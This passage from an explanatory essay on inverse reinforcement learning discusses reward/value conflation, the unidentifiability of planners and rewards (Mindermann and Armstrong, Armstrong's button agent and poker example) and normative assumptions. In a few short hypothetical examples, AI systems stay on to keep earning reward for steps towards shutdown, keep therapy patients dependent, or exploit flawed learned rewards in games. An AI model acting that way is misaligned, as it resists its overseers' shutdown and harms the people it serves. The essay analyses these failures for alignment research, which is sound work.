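where w, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. (They call it β, which here already stands for reliability of choice.) With w at 0.10, a robot that maximises r̂ still takes Nina to every concert. At about 0.13 its best policy changes, and from then on it keeps her in the queue for ever. It collects the learned reward for queuing every day, whereas a concert would commit it to waiting about fifteen days for the next queue. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a w of slightly more than 0.002 has the same effect.

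Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to an average of −1. In the appendix to the 2025 version, they show that M above 9/w² and ε below w/3 are sufficient, although the concert figures show that a much smaller M can be enough. I am most worried by how abruptly the behaviour changes in this example. Below the threshold, the robot's choices are perfect, so someone testing it would get no warning.

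The example only works if the environment has some states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often, and others with a high value that it can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. The concert is a state of the first kind, and the queue is one of the second. Warm feet at work aren't of the first kind, because Nina can enjoy them all day, so a slight confusion about her socks would probably harm her less unless the robot could hand her one pair after another.

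The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that their definition of conflation is too strict for real settings. Their evidence beyond that example comes from video games. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there. The learned reward rose as it climbed, which suggests that people had approved of climbing because it led to the key. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. These outcomes fit the theory, but they come from a couple of games, and the learned rewards had other faults. The Private Eye agent sometimes jumped and missed, apparently because the reward also gave credit for near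 misses.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. An AI that learned to value these short periods of resistance as ends in themselves could keep asking for them indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would stop coming. In another example, the person wants the AI to shut down, but the AI earns reward for each step towards shutting down, so it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

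### What people reveal when they compare clips

A learner trained on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, as in Skalse and colleagues' result, usually assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to pick the clip with the higher total.

Van Roy gives a simple case where this assumption fails. A robot on a grid gets a reward only for reaching the treasure in one corner. It moves towards the treasure in one clip and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither, so the learner expects the person to have no preference. Most people would pick the first clip. Similarly, Nina would prefer a clip of herself opening the sock drawer to one in which she walks past it, even if both end in the bedroom.

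Marklund and colleagues therefore suppose that people also count the value of the state where the clip stops:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + V(final state)

The paper then examines a learner that leaves out the last term. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the learner conflates reward and value completely (w = 1). In the concert example, the robot would then keep Nina queuing even if M were only 1.08, barely more than she loses by queuing for a day. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, but w = 0.13 was already enough for the learner to go wrong.

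How people give credit for progress matters. In 2024, Knox and colleagues studied learned rewards equal to the advantage of an action, which is the value of taking it minus the value of the state where the person takes it. Marklund and colleagues report that such a reward preserves the best policies. It does so because, apart from a constant, advantage is the true reward with value as the shaping potential. Staying in the queue leaves Nina's position no better, so it has an advantage of about −2.1, however high the value of being there. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. Advantage also depends on the state and the action, so it can send Nina to the wrong drawer after she moves her socks.

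To fix this, Van Roy proposes including the final value in the learner's model and learning both r and V from people's choices. In principle, the learner can then calculate a state's reward by taking its value, subtracting the average value of the next state, and adding the long-run average reward. The queue's value is about 2.12 below the concert's, and adding the average reward of 1.12 gives −1, the queue's true reward. But this calculation needs Nina's own expectations about what comes next. If the learner doesn't account for her expecting a concert after the queue, it will go on treating the queue's value as a reward. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a learner can separate reward and value perfectly, and their theorem is about slight errors.

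### Long plans and short records

Steinhardt and Evans had already argued that long-term plans make it easy to mistake means for ends. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal can predict all of them, but small errors about how the plan works could lower its accuracy below 99 per cent. A learner that selects for predictive accuracy might then choose the model that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

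The error would show if a shortcut became available, such as the heated floor for Nina. The model that leaves out the person's goal predicts that they will carry on with the boring task, and a robot relying on it might even block the shortcut to protect their supposed enjoyment of the task.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of real behaviour reveal the plan behind it. Someone studying for an exam spends more time on the topics likely to come up, and someone who merely enjoyed reading notes wouldn't. They find this reasonable but point out that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated language as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees. The tree structure made a difference only in uncommon cases, and the same could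 be true of people's plans.

The available records make it harder to tell means from ends. Internet companies hold many short snapshots of different people, and two people who act differently may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Even long records of one person tend to leave out what happens offline. A company may know that a student read course notes every evening but have no record of the exam or internship that followed. Nina's robot has the same problem because it never leaves the bedroom. In a note introducing the post, Shah writes that short-term data would not be a problem if the learner had the person's entire policy. That policy would include what Nina does on a heated floor, so this part of the problem comes from missing data and is more tractable than the case of the rock.

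But Nina's ignorance can also spoil the data, as it did with the closed café. If she doesn't know that the hotel floor is warm, she will go to the drawer as usual, and the observation that should have refuted the sock reward will seem to confirm it. Steinhardt and Evans note that the learner can also go wrong when a person knows more than it realises. A sensible plan can then look irrational, and the learner may invent a strange preference to explain it.

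### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different difficulty, which he calls the value generalisation problem. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to act on. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run away from one, so no record of his behaviour contains this preference. A more capable AI can affect more outcomes of this kind, including unprecedented disasters, for which there is no behaviour to learn from.

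His proposal is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health. In another example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. The learner infers that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values avoiding flu. It could also have predicted the vaccination from her wish to avoid flu and her belief in the vaccine. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, he argues, might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding and stop there. A utility function can record that she values both things, but not that she values one because of the other.

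To keep that information, he divides the value of an outcome o into a part of its own and the difference that the person expects it to make to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

If Miriam thinks the vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and avoiding flu is worth 10 to her, the vaccine's impact is 2. If she is already immune, its impact is 0. On Nina's stone floor, socks raise her chance of warm feet from 0 to 1, so their impact is 1 if warm feet are worth 1 to her. On a heated floor, their impact is 0. A robot that represented Nina's preferences this way could predict that she would welcome a heated floor or a pair of slippers without having seen her with either.

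This would fix how the learner stores what it knows and let it apply a correct understanding to new situations, but it would not by itself tell the learner which goals are terminal. If socks are worth 1 to Nina in total, they could have no reward of their own and an impact of 1, a reward of 1 and no impact, or half of each. Her behaviour on ordinary mornings is consistent with all of these. A robot that wrongly decided she wanted socks for their own sake would generalise that mistake too, and could infer that she would value a knitting machine, a flock of sheep and a sock factory next door.

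De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, citing evidence from neuroscience that people compute expected value. I think this evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that expected-value reasoning can explain how people derive instrumental goals from terminal ones. The terminal goals could still be numerous and unrelated. For example, if Nina has never seen the sea but would love it for its own sake, we could not learn this from anything about her feet.

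The inference also relies on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. His formula would let the AI trace the wish to smoke back to that mistake, but he leaves open whether the AI should serve the wish the person has or the one they would have if they knew better.

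## An agent that presses buttons: one behaviour, opposite utilities

In the forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent called H in a world with three buttons. H can press B(0) or B(1), and an outsider can press X. H begins by pressing B(0) every turn. When the outsider presses X, H switches to B(1), and a second press of X switches it back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire program, so anyone who has read it knows everything H will do.

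Armstrong offers three reward functions that H might have. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of B(0) while X is off and of B(1) while X is on. X is on after an odd number of presses and off otherwise. Under R(0), pressing X is like coercive brain surgery, because it makes H work against its own interests. Under R(1), pressing X frees H from an annoying social obligation. Under R(2), pressing X changes which button H enjoys, and H gets what it wants throughout.

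An AI built to serve H should guard X under R(0), press it at once under R(1), and ignore it under R(2). H's behaviour fits all three, and at least two more:

| Reward function | B(0), X off | B(1), X off | B(0), X on | B(1), X on | How H must be choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Well until X is on, then badly |
| R(1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Badly until X is on, then well |
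| R(2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always well |
| −R(2) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always as badly as possible |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Without regard to reward |

R(2) gives 1 whatever H does, so it is the same constant reward that a rock maximises perfectly. One reader asked Armstrong why he didn't include the total number of presses as a possible reward. H presses exactly one button every turn, so that reward would also be constant.

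Other readers doubted that H wants anything. One argued that a thermostat is more like a human than H is, since a thermostat at least measures the temperature and has a setting. Another gave the example of a retractable pen, which marks the paper until somebody presses its button, and said that the question of what the pen values doesn't apply. He argued that a reward function belongs to a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the best. Fitting one to anything else, he said, is like adding epicycles until the planets fit orbits around the Earth.

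Armstrong replied that H was an example, not a proof, and that many human values we haven't examined closely are influenced by things whose relevance is unclear to us, much as X influences H. He also pointed out that the same problem arises with a chess program, which does look ahead. If it keeps its bishops, it may be designed to keep them, or it may be designed to win but have a bug that makes it overvalue them.

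*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. H adapts to X in a frame where any change in output counts as adapting, but not in one where a system that always gives the same output for the same input counts as fixed. The objection about the pen may therefore be fair to H, but it doesn't show the same about people, who predict consequences and also make mistakes.

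### A planner for every reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong generalise the example. They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as the observed person does. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner p_π that outputs the policy π whatever reward function it receives. It returns π whether the reward function favours tea or penalises it. Behaviour therefore doesn't restrict the reward function unless we also restrict the planner.

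Three compatible pairs stand out because anyone can build them from the policy alone. They use the greedy planner p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π, which, as with the rock, gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. The planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R).

- Fully rational: (p_g, R_π). The only action worth anything is the one the person takes, so the greedy planner takes it.
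- Fully anti-rational: (−p_g, −R_π). The person gets −1 for everything they do, and always does it because they always choose the worst.
- Indifferent: (p_π, 0). The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.

The minus signs cancel for every pair, because −p(−R) = p(R). So if Ruth likes coffee and pursues it sensibly, her behaviour also fits a Ruth who hates coffee but is incompetent in exactly the way that makes her keep getting it.

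Further observation can't distinguish between these pairs. Suppose the learner sees the person take action a in state s. All compatible pairs produce the same policy, so they all predict a in s. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probability of each pair by the same number, which leaves the odds between them unchanged. The same is true in every state, so even observing the whole policy wouldn't change the odds.

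H is small enough to count. It has two states and two actions, which allow four policies. A planner assigns one of the four to each reward function, so for the five reward functions in the table there are 4⁵ = 1,024 planners. Exactly 256 of them turn R(0) into H's actual policy, another 256 turn R(1) into it, and the same goes for the other three, though some planners do so for several rewards at once. A learner that begins with all the planners equally likely will find that H's behaviour has a probability of 1/4 under every reward function, and will finish with the beliefs it started with. In general,

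P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

and Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the left-hand side is undefined until somebody supplies P(p). They regard this as an instance of Hume's argument that no amount of fact about what is will yield a conclusion about what ought to be.

Watching the person in a second environment doesn't help here, although it helped a lot when the learner knew the planner. The policy already covers every environment, and p_π can reproduce all of it.

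One reader of Armstrong's post hoped to find behaviour that would be a mistake whatever the person wanted. In the reader's example, someone swaps tokens A and E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A, and ends up with one E fewer than before. The reader acknowledged that this is a mistake only if trading has no value in itself. To a person who enjoys haggling, three rounds of it may be worth an E.

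### What the wrong reward costs

Suppose H runs for 100 turns and an AI controls X. If the AI settles on R(0), it keeps X off throughout, and H scores 100 under R(0). If the true reward was R(1), H scores 0, the lowest possible score. The AI could hedge by keeping X off for 50 turns and on for 50, which scores 50 under either reward. It can't guarantee more, because each turn counts under only one of the two rewards.

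Regret measures such losses. The regret of a policy is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that this one earns:

Reg(π, R) = V\*_R − V^π_R

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about learners whose information about the reward may be arbitrarily corrupted. Mindermann and Armstrong apply it to learners that know nothing about the planner. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

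To see why the bound holds, let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when the true reward is R and the AI follows some terrible policy. Any other policy falls short of the best policy under R, and falls short of the terrible policy under −R, where the terrible policy does well. These two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. The AI can't tell from behaviour whether it faces R or −R, because each reward has a planner that fits the behaviour.

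An AI that commits to one reward function can produce the worst outcome available, because it may maximise R when the true reward function is −R. An AI that settled on −R(2), for example, would conclude that every button press is bad for H and would shut H off as soon as possible.

The bound describes only the worst case, and the reward that makes the AI's policy look terrible could be one that nobody would seriously attribute to a person. The theorem also wasn't new. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that an unknown planner plays the same part as the unknown corruption in the earlier work, so carrying the theorem over can't have taken much effort. The reviewer considered the result about simplicity the important one and recommended giving it more space.

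### Why a shorter explanation is no better

Many results in learning theory show that nothing can be learned without assumptions, and the usual solution is to prefer simpler hypotheses. A thousand sunrises fit both the rule that the sun rises every day and the rule that it rises for a thousand days and then stops, but the first rule is shorter. Armstrong initially thought that preferring simpler hypotheses might also work for value learning.

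The most general version of the idea uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A learner can give each hypothesis a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program.

Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R), including the one that best describes the person. Adding an instruction to apply p to R gives a program for the policy π. Adding a short instruction to output π and ignore the reward gives the indifferent pair. To get the rational pair instead, add an instruction to give 1 for doing what π does, together with the greedy planner, which most programming languages can express as a simple loop. The anti-rational pair needs two more minus signs. None of these instructions depends on the person, so

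K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. Applied to the simplest compatible pair of all, this means that each of the three degenerate pairs is within c of the minimum. By the same reasoning, (p, R) and (−p, −R) are within c of each other.

Mindermann and Armstrong also considered several changes to the measure. Counting only the length of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is as short as possible, and counting only the planner favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three. But a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest could get around this requirement by dividing the complexity between planner and reward.

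Penalising running time looks more promising. The greedy planner has to compute π's action once for every available action to find the best one under R_π, so with a hundred actions it takes about a hundred times as long as π. The indifferent pair avoids this slowdown because it runs π only once. Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that the other two pairs can avoid it too, if planners are allowed to read a reward function's source code. A modified greedy planner detects code that merely wraps π, then runs π directly.

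### Whether a constant is small

The inequality limits how much longer the degenerate pairs can be than the right one, but it doesn't show that they are shorter. If each degenerate pair were 20 bits longer than the right one, a learner using this prior would consider the right pair about a million times more likely than any one of them. The prior depends on the difference between the lengths, even though 20 bits must be a tiny fraction of a full description of a person's behaviour.

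A one-bit difference in length can reverse the AI's ranking of plans. Suppose the AI considers only R and −R and acts on their probability-weighted average. If their pairs are equally long, the average is zero and the AI treats the person as having no preferences, as it would a rock. If the pair with R is one bit shorter, R has a probability of 2/3, the average is R/3, and the AI ranks every plan correctly. If the pair with R is one bit longer, the average is −R/3 and the AI ranks every plan backwards.

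The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the constant in the submitted draft could be large, which would make the result unimpressive, and asked for an upper bound. The published version changed the formal statement but still gives no numerical bound, and calls a language reasonable if the constant c is "intuitively low enough".

Mindermann and Armstrong therefore need a second claim, that the right pair is considerably longer than the shortest one. They conjecture this and give three arguments for it.

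The first concerns information about mistakes. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A pair that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how far it moves each person, and do the same for every other bias. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information, because the indifferent and rational pairs involve no mistakes and the anti-rational person makes the same mistake at every step.

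The second is that people disagree about what counts as rational. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite 1974 work on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles where common answers break a standard axiom of decision theory. The participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of Ruth's behaviour would therefore contain information about whoever made it that her behaviour alone doesn't provide.

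Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without agreeing on one. Revealed preference theory, the most explicit attempt, assumes that people choose rationally. It works as an approximation, but it implies that anyone who failed to achieve an achievable goal never wanted to achieve it.

### Getting the moon for free

The argument from information has a gap, because a description can contain more than the data and still be the shortest way of producing them. A program that calculates a port's high tides for the next century from the motions of the moon and the sun could be much shorter than a table of those tides, even though it would also contain the moon's position on any given night, which isn't in the table. In the same way, if a brain really produced behaviour by feeding its wants into a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour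 might compute the right pair along the way, and including the biases would add no length. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since the shortest way to build them would be to start from the right one. Mindermann and Armstrong's proofs don't rule this out.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that brains work like this. It argues that a single mechanism, the completion of patterns learned from society, can reproduce everything that preference-based theories explain, and that rational choice is one of these patterns. Theories of rational choice need a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context, so the paper claims its account is simpler. If it is right, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain no reward function, and a learner that needs one has to add it. But the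 paper measures simplicity by the number of mechanisms. Kolmogorov complexity is measured in bits, and a network that has learned a society's norms could take many bits to describe.

The construction of degenerate pairs looks suspiciously strong because it also works on physics, where physicists seem to do well by preferring simple theories. Suppose laws L and initial conditions C together produce E, the whole history of the universe. Empty initial conditions with the law "E happens" produce the same history, as do initial conditions E with a law that does nothing. Either pair can be described by using L and C to generate E, so its description is only slightly longer than that of L and C.

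Physicists need to separate laws from initial conditions to say what would have happened if the conditions had been different. Under the law "E happens", for example, the tides would be unchanged if the moon were half as heavy. Physicists don't need the separation to predict events, because every way of separating them produces E. They can also set up many different initial conditions in a laboratory and see the same laws operate on all of them, whereas nobody can keep Ruth's planner as it is, install a new reward function and see what she does. The value learner still needs the separation, because it is supposed to serve her reward function and improve on her planner.

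*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) comes close to supplying the missing experiment. It accepts that many pairs fit the same behaviour and that a preference for simplicity isn't enough. Its method learns how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the reward is already known. For example, an experimenter might pay people a pound for each puzzle they solve and observe how they fall short. This works if the pound is all they want and if they approach other activities, such as making breakfast, the same way they approach puzzles.

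### Ruling out the absurd pairs

None of the three degenerate pairs is hard to exclude by hand. A reader of Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this choice was enough to rule out rewards that favour stabbing, and probably those indifferent between the two. More such examples would exclude more of the harmful rewards, and he proposed fitting a planner and a reward function to a large set of them, penalising the complexity of both.

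Armstrong agreed that each absurd reward takes at most one bit to exclude. But a vast number of wrong rewards remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and he suspected that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would in effect have written the right one by hand. The reader wasn't persuaded, and thought rejecting Occam's razor showed little about other obvious constraints. Armstrong replied that he would have to see those constraints written out before he had any confidence in them.

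Another reader suggested requiring that people be much better than random at getting what they want and that the planner run quickly. He added that this tends to pick out simple instrumental goals, which is the mistake the robot made about Nina's socks. A further objection was that if people's actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands, a learner that assumes people are better than random will infer that they want that future.

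A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed assuming only that people learn. A hungry toddler is offered a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the toddler reliably takes the cupcake. The trend suggests that the toddler prefers the cupcake, though any one choice might have been an accident. The assumption also rules out an anti-rational toddler, who would have moved towards whatever tasted worse.

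*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines how much this assumption reveals about an agent's preferences. It considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with the best available strategy shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a learner prefers in each state. The toddler's choices would show a preference for the cupcake over the cricket, but not how strong it is. If there were also a biscuit on the table, the choices might not show whether it ranked second. To bound the error in the whole reward function, the paper needs a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality. It acknowledges that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the value of every action exactly.

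Even the toddler's preference for cupcakes, which grows with repetition, could be a bad habit forming rather than progress. The fifty choices alone don't rule that out.

### When somebody supplies the planner

Most researchers avoid the problem by fixing the form of the planner in advance. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers the details from what a person does. It leaves the choice of memory model to the researcher and assumes that the person and the learner both know how the environment works. The paper acknowledges that the memory model in its experiments is probably too simple for realistic agents. The approach can be useful, but if someone's lapses came from haste, a learner whose model includes only memory would have to explain them some other way.

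Even the right planner would not always be enough. Ruth's robot could go wrong by planning with a different discount factor from hers, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds the same problem with people who discount hyperbolically, like Alice, who put off her paper until the last day. It proves that the problem arises in every non-trivial environment that comes to an end, whenever the person and the AI weigh the next step differently against the present one. An AI could then know exactly how Alice procrastinates and still be unable to calculate what she would do if she stopped procrastinating.

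### Where the programming language comes in

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that their result is false in a contrived language where the single character 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. The lengths any two languages assign to the same pair differ by at most the length of a translator between the languages, but that translator can be arbitrarily long. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

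The result about the degenerate pairs depends fairly little on the choice of language, since any language that can express π would have to be very odd to make "follow π and ignore the reward" long. The conjecture that the right pair is long depends on the language much more. A language with short built-in words for wanting, forgetting and giving in to temptation might describe Ruth's mornings very briefly. People may have something like this language in their heads. Mindermann and Armstrong compare judgements of rationality to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to write down as an algorithm. But anyone who chose such a language for a machine would be building in the human view of other humans, and could hardly claim to have derived that view from simplicity.

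Economists have met a similar difficulty. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes Milton Friedman's view that a choice between hypotheses which fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, and that simplicity can't be defined completely objectively. He still advised scientists to choose one. The paper objects that he never explained why they should, and that Occam's razor has no evident connection to making good decisions. The objection seems right for H, because an AI that kept X on for half the time would avoid the worst outcome under both R(0) and R(1) without having to decide which was simpler.

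### Neural networks

No practical system can search all possible programs, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Machine-learning systems use regularisation instead, for example by penalising large weights in a neural network. In his introduction to Armstrong's post, Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other techniques. He still takes the proof as a sign that they would also fall short.

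For one common technique, the result about opposite rewards holds exactly. Suppose one network computes the reward and passes it to a second network, which acts as the planner. If we flip the sign of every weight in the last layer of the reward network, and of every weight through which the planner reads the reward, the combined system behaves exactly as before, but its reward function becomes its negative. A penalty on the squares of the weights is also unchanged, because a number and its negative have the same square. If training starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, it will arrive at R and −R equally often.

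The indifferent pair is harder to assess. Setting the last layer of the reward network to zero reduces the penalty, but the planner then has to produce the whole policy, which may require larger weights. Whether the total penalty is lower depends on the sizes of the two networks and how the designer connects them.

A designer can break the tie between R and −R, which simplicity couldn't do, by building a step into the planner that picks the option with the highest reward, or by starting the planner off close to rational. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a promising attempt at the second approach, in which the planner network starts out noisily rational and then adapts to an agent that makes systematic mistakes.

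### Seeing only part of the policy

No one ever observes a complete policy. This makes the learner's problem harder, because any pair that fits everything Ruth would do also fits the part that someone has seen.

Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because her answer is also something she does and so is part of her policy. If she says that she wants coffee and only makes tea out of habit, every compatible pair predicts that she will say so, including the one in which she is anti-rational. The learner can use her answer as evidence of what she wants only if it assumes that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell the truth.

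Behaviour can reveal a lot about an agent when its goals are already known. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals with several steps. An algorithm can use such an agent's policy to estimate the probability that each action leads to each state. For n-step goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it. The researcher chooses the goals and recovers the agent's model of the world, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong's learner knows how the world works and must infer the person's goal without knowing how the person turns goals into actions. Such results are also hard to get without full observation. An earlier theorem of the same kind assumes unlimited exact queries to the agent's policy, and *Math for AI safety* lists the number of ordinary observations needed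 as an open problem.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), work from 2025 proved that what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour is limited by differences between the agent's picture of the world and the world itself, and by changes in its surroundings. The paper therefore looks inside language-model agents for representations that bear on their goals, without assuming that those goals are a particular reward function. This could distinguish agents that behave identically for different reasons. It wouldn't help with H, whose program is already open to inspection and contains a rule for switching buttons but no reward.

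## Alice at the poker table: the assumptions people use to read one another

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Bob raises, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think she has the worse cards, and hope that winning the hand will make him more receptive to her later in the evening.

Armstrong presents this hand in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* and credits it to Xavier O'Rourke. Armstrong wanted a realistic case because the argument about planners and rewards involves fully anti-rational agents, which readers tend to dismiss as ridiculous. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She will think that pair very unlikely if she treats his cards as random, but she may think he probably has it if she goes by how confidently he has been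 betting.

Say the pot holds £100 and calling costs her £50. With a 99 per cent chance of winning, calling gains her 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 = £98.50 on average. With a 10 per cent chance, it loses her £35. She has no money left to raise with, so she can only call or fold:

| | Wants money | Wants to lose to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to win | Call | Fold |
| Expects to lose | Fold | Call |

An observer who begins by thinking all four combinations of Alice's beliefs and wants equally likely can rule out two when she calls. The other two remain equally likely, so the chance that she wants money is still one half. The observer has learned only how her beliefs and wants go together, and would need to know one to work out the other.

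Most onlookers start with more than that. Suppose one thinks that nine poker players in ten want money, and that nine in ten who hold four tens expect to win. The onlooker then gives a probability of 0.81 to Alice wanting money and expecting to win, and 0.01 to her wanting Bob and expecting to lose. When Alice calls, the onlooker becomes almost 99 per cent sure that she wants money. If she had folded, the two remaining combinations would have had a probability of 0.09 each, and the onlooker's confidence that she wants money would have fallen from 90 per cent to 50 per cent.

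### Watching more of Alice's life

Armstrong at first doubted that watching Alice for longer would show whether she mainly wants money or Bob. Even if she mainly wants money, she might go home with Bob as a consolation prize, and if she mainly wants Bob, she might have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. She may also lie if asked, since people have strong reasons to mislead others about their desires and their poker strategy. One reader added that Alice may not know what she wants, and may decide she wanted Bob all along if she ends up with him.

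In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that the uncertainty doesn't really last. Sooner or later Bob will flirt with Alice, or she will confide in a close friend or glimpse his cards. If she sees that he has the winning pair and calls anyway, we will conclude that she isn't after the money.

That conclusion relies on much that we haven't observed. We assume that Alice recognised the cards, knows the rules, and acts on what she knows. Without such assumptions, we couldn't rule out an Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly as the money-seeking Alice does. This Alice would ignore his flirting, tell her friends that she only came to win, and fold when she saw the winning pair. Armstrong considers her a perfectly plausible agent who isn't human according to our models of what being human means.

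*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls two sets of preferences prediction-identical if they predict the same behaviour. When two theories in physics make the same predictions, we can use either one. With Alice the choice matters, because an AI would help her win or lose the hand depending on which account of her preferences it believed.

The assumptions that rule out the strange Alice are so familiar that people hardly notice them. One example, which *Humans interpreting humans* presents as an "astounding" statement, is that somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, people can judge one another's motives and rationality because they have a theory of mind that varies little from person to person and gives similar results when they apply it to themselves. This explains why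 Alice's friends agree about her. Their agreement is good evidence that they share a theory, but it is evidence about Alice only if the theory is right about people like her.

An observer who lacked this theory could badly misjudge what people want. A discussion in *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* considers an alien who notices profitable trades, sees that we don't make them, and infers that we don't want to be rich. One participant suggested pointing out a trade to someone. If they then took it, they presumably hadn't noticed it before. But it can be hard to tell what a person has noticed, since they might have seen the trade long ago, taken a better one and forgotten about it.

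In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer*, another participant agrees that anyone trying to help an alien should first learn its theory of mind and be very conservative until then. But the participant would be surprised if a very intelligent learner found this impossible. The theorem about planners and rewards leaves open that it is possible, but shows that the learner would need something besides the alien's behaviour.

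### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

Observation alone can't establish what counts as a preference or a mistake, so an observer has to assume something about it. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption. One example is that people are less rational when they are drunk. Another is that someone who regrets a choice probably wanted something else.

Armstrong describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because he thinks people already share most of the assumptions it needs. Designers could extract the assumptions people use to interpret one another, rather than derive them from first principles, and build them into a value learner. They would then have to resolve the contradictions in what each person wants, which he expects to be messy but doable.

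A reader asked why learning how people infer values should be easier than learning the values themselves. Armstrong replied that learning what Alice wants doesn't reveal what Bob wants, whereas a method of inference could be applied to both. He also argued that the method is part of the definition of human values, because there is a fact about how people model one another's values but no separate object called "human values" for a learner to find.

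Philosophers studied a similar problem much earlier, under the name "radical interpretation". In a 1973 essay with that title, Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so an interpreter has to infer two unknowns from each remark, as Alice's observers do from her call. In an example from a later essay, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

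According to Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out what they mean on that basis. He argued that interpreters have to assume this, because if we took someone to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have no grounds for saying that they had beliefs at all.

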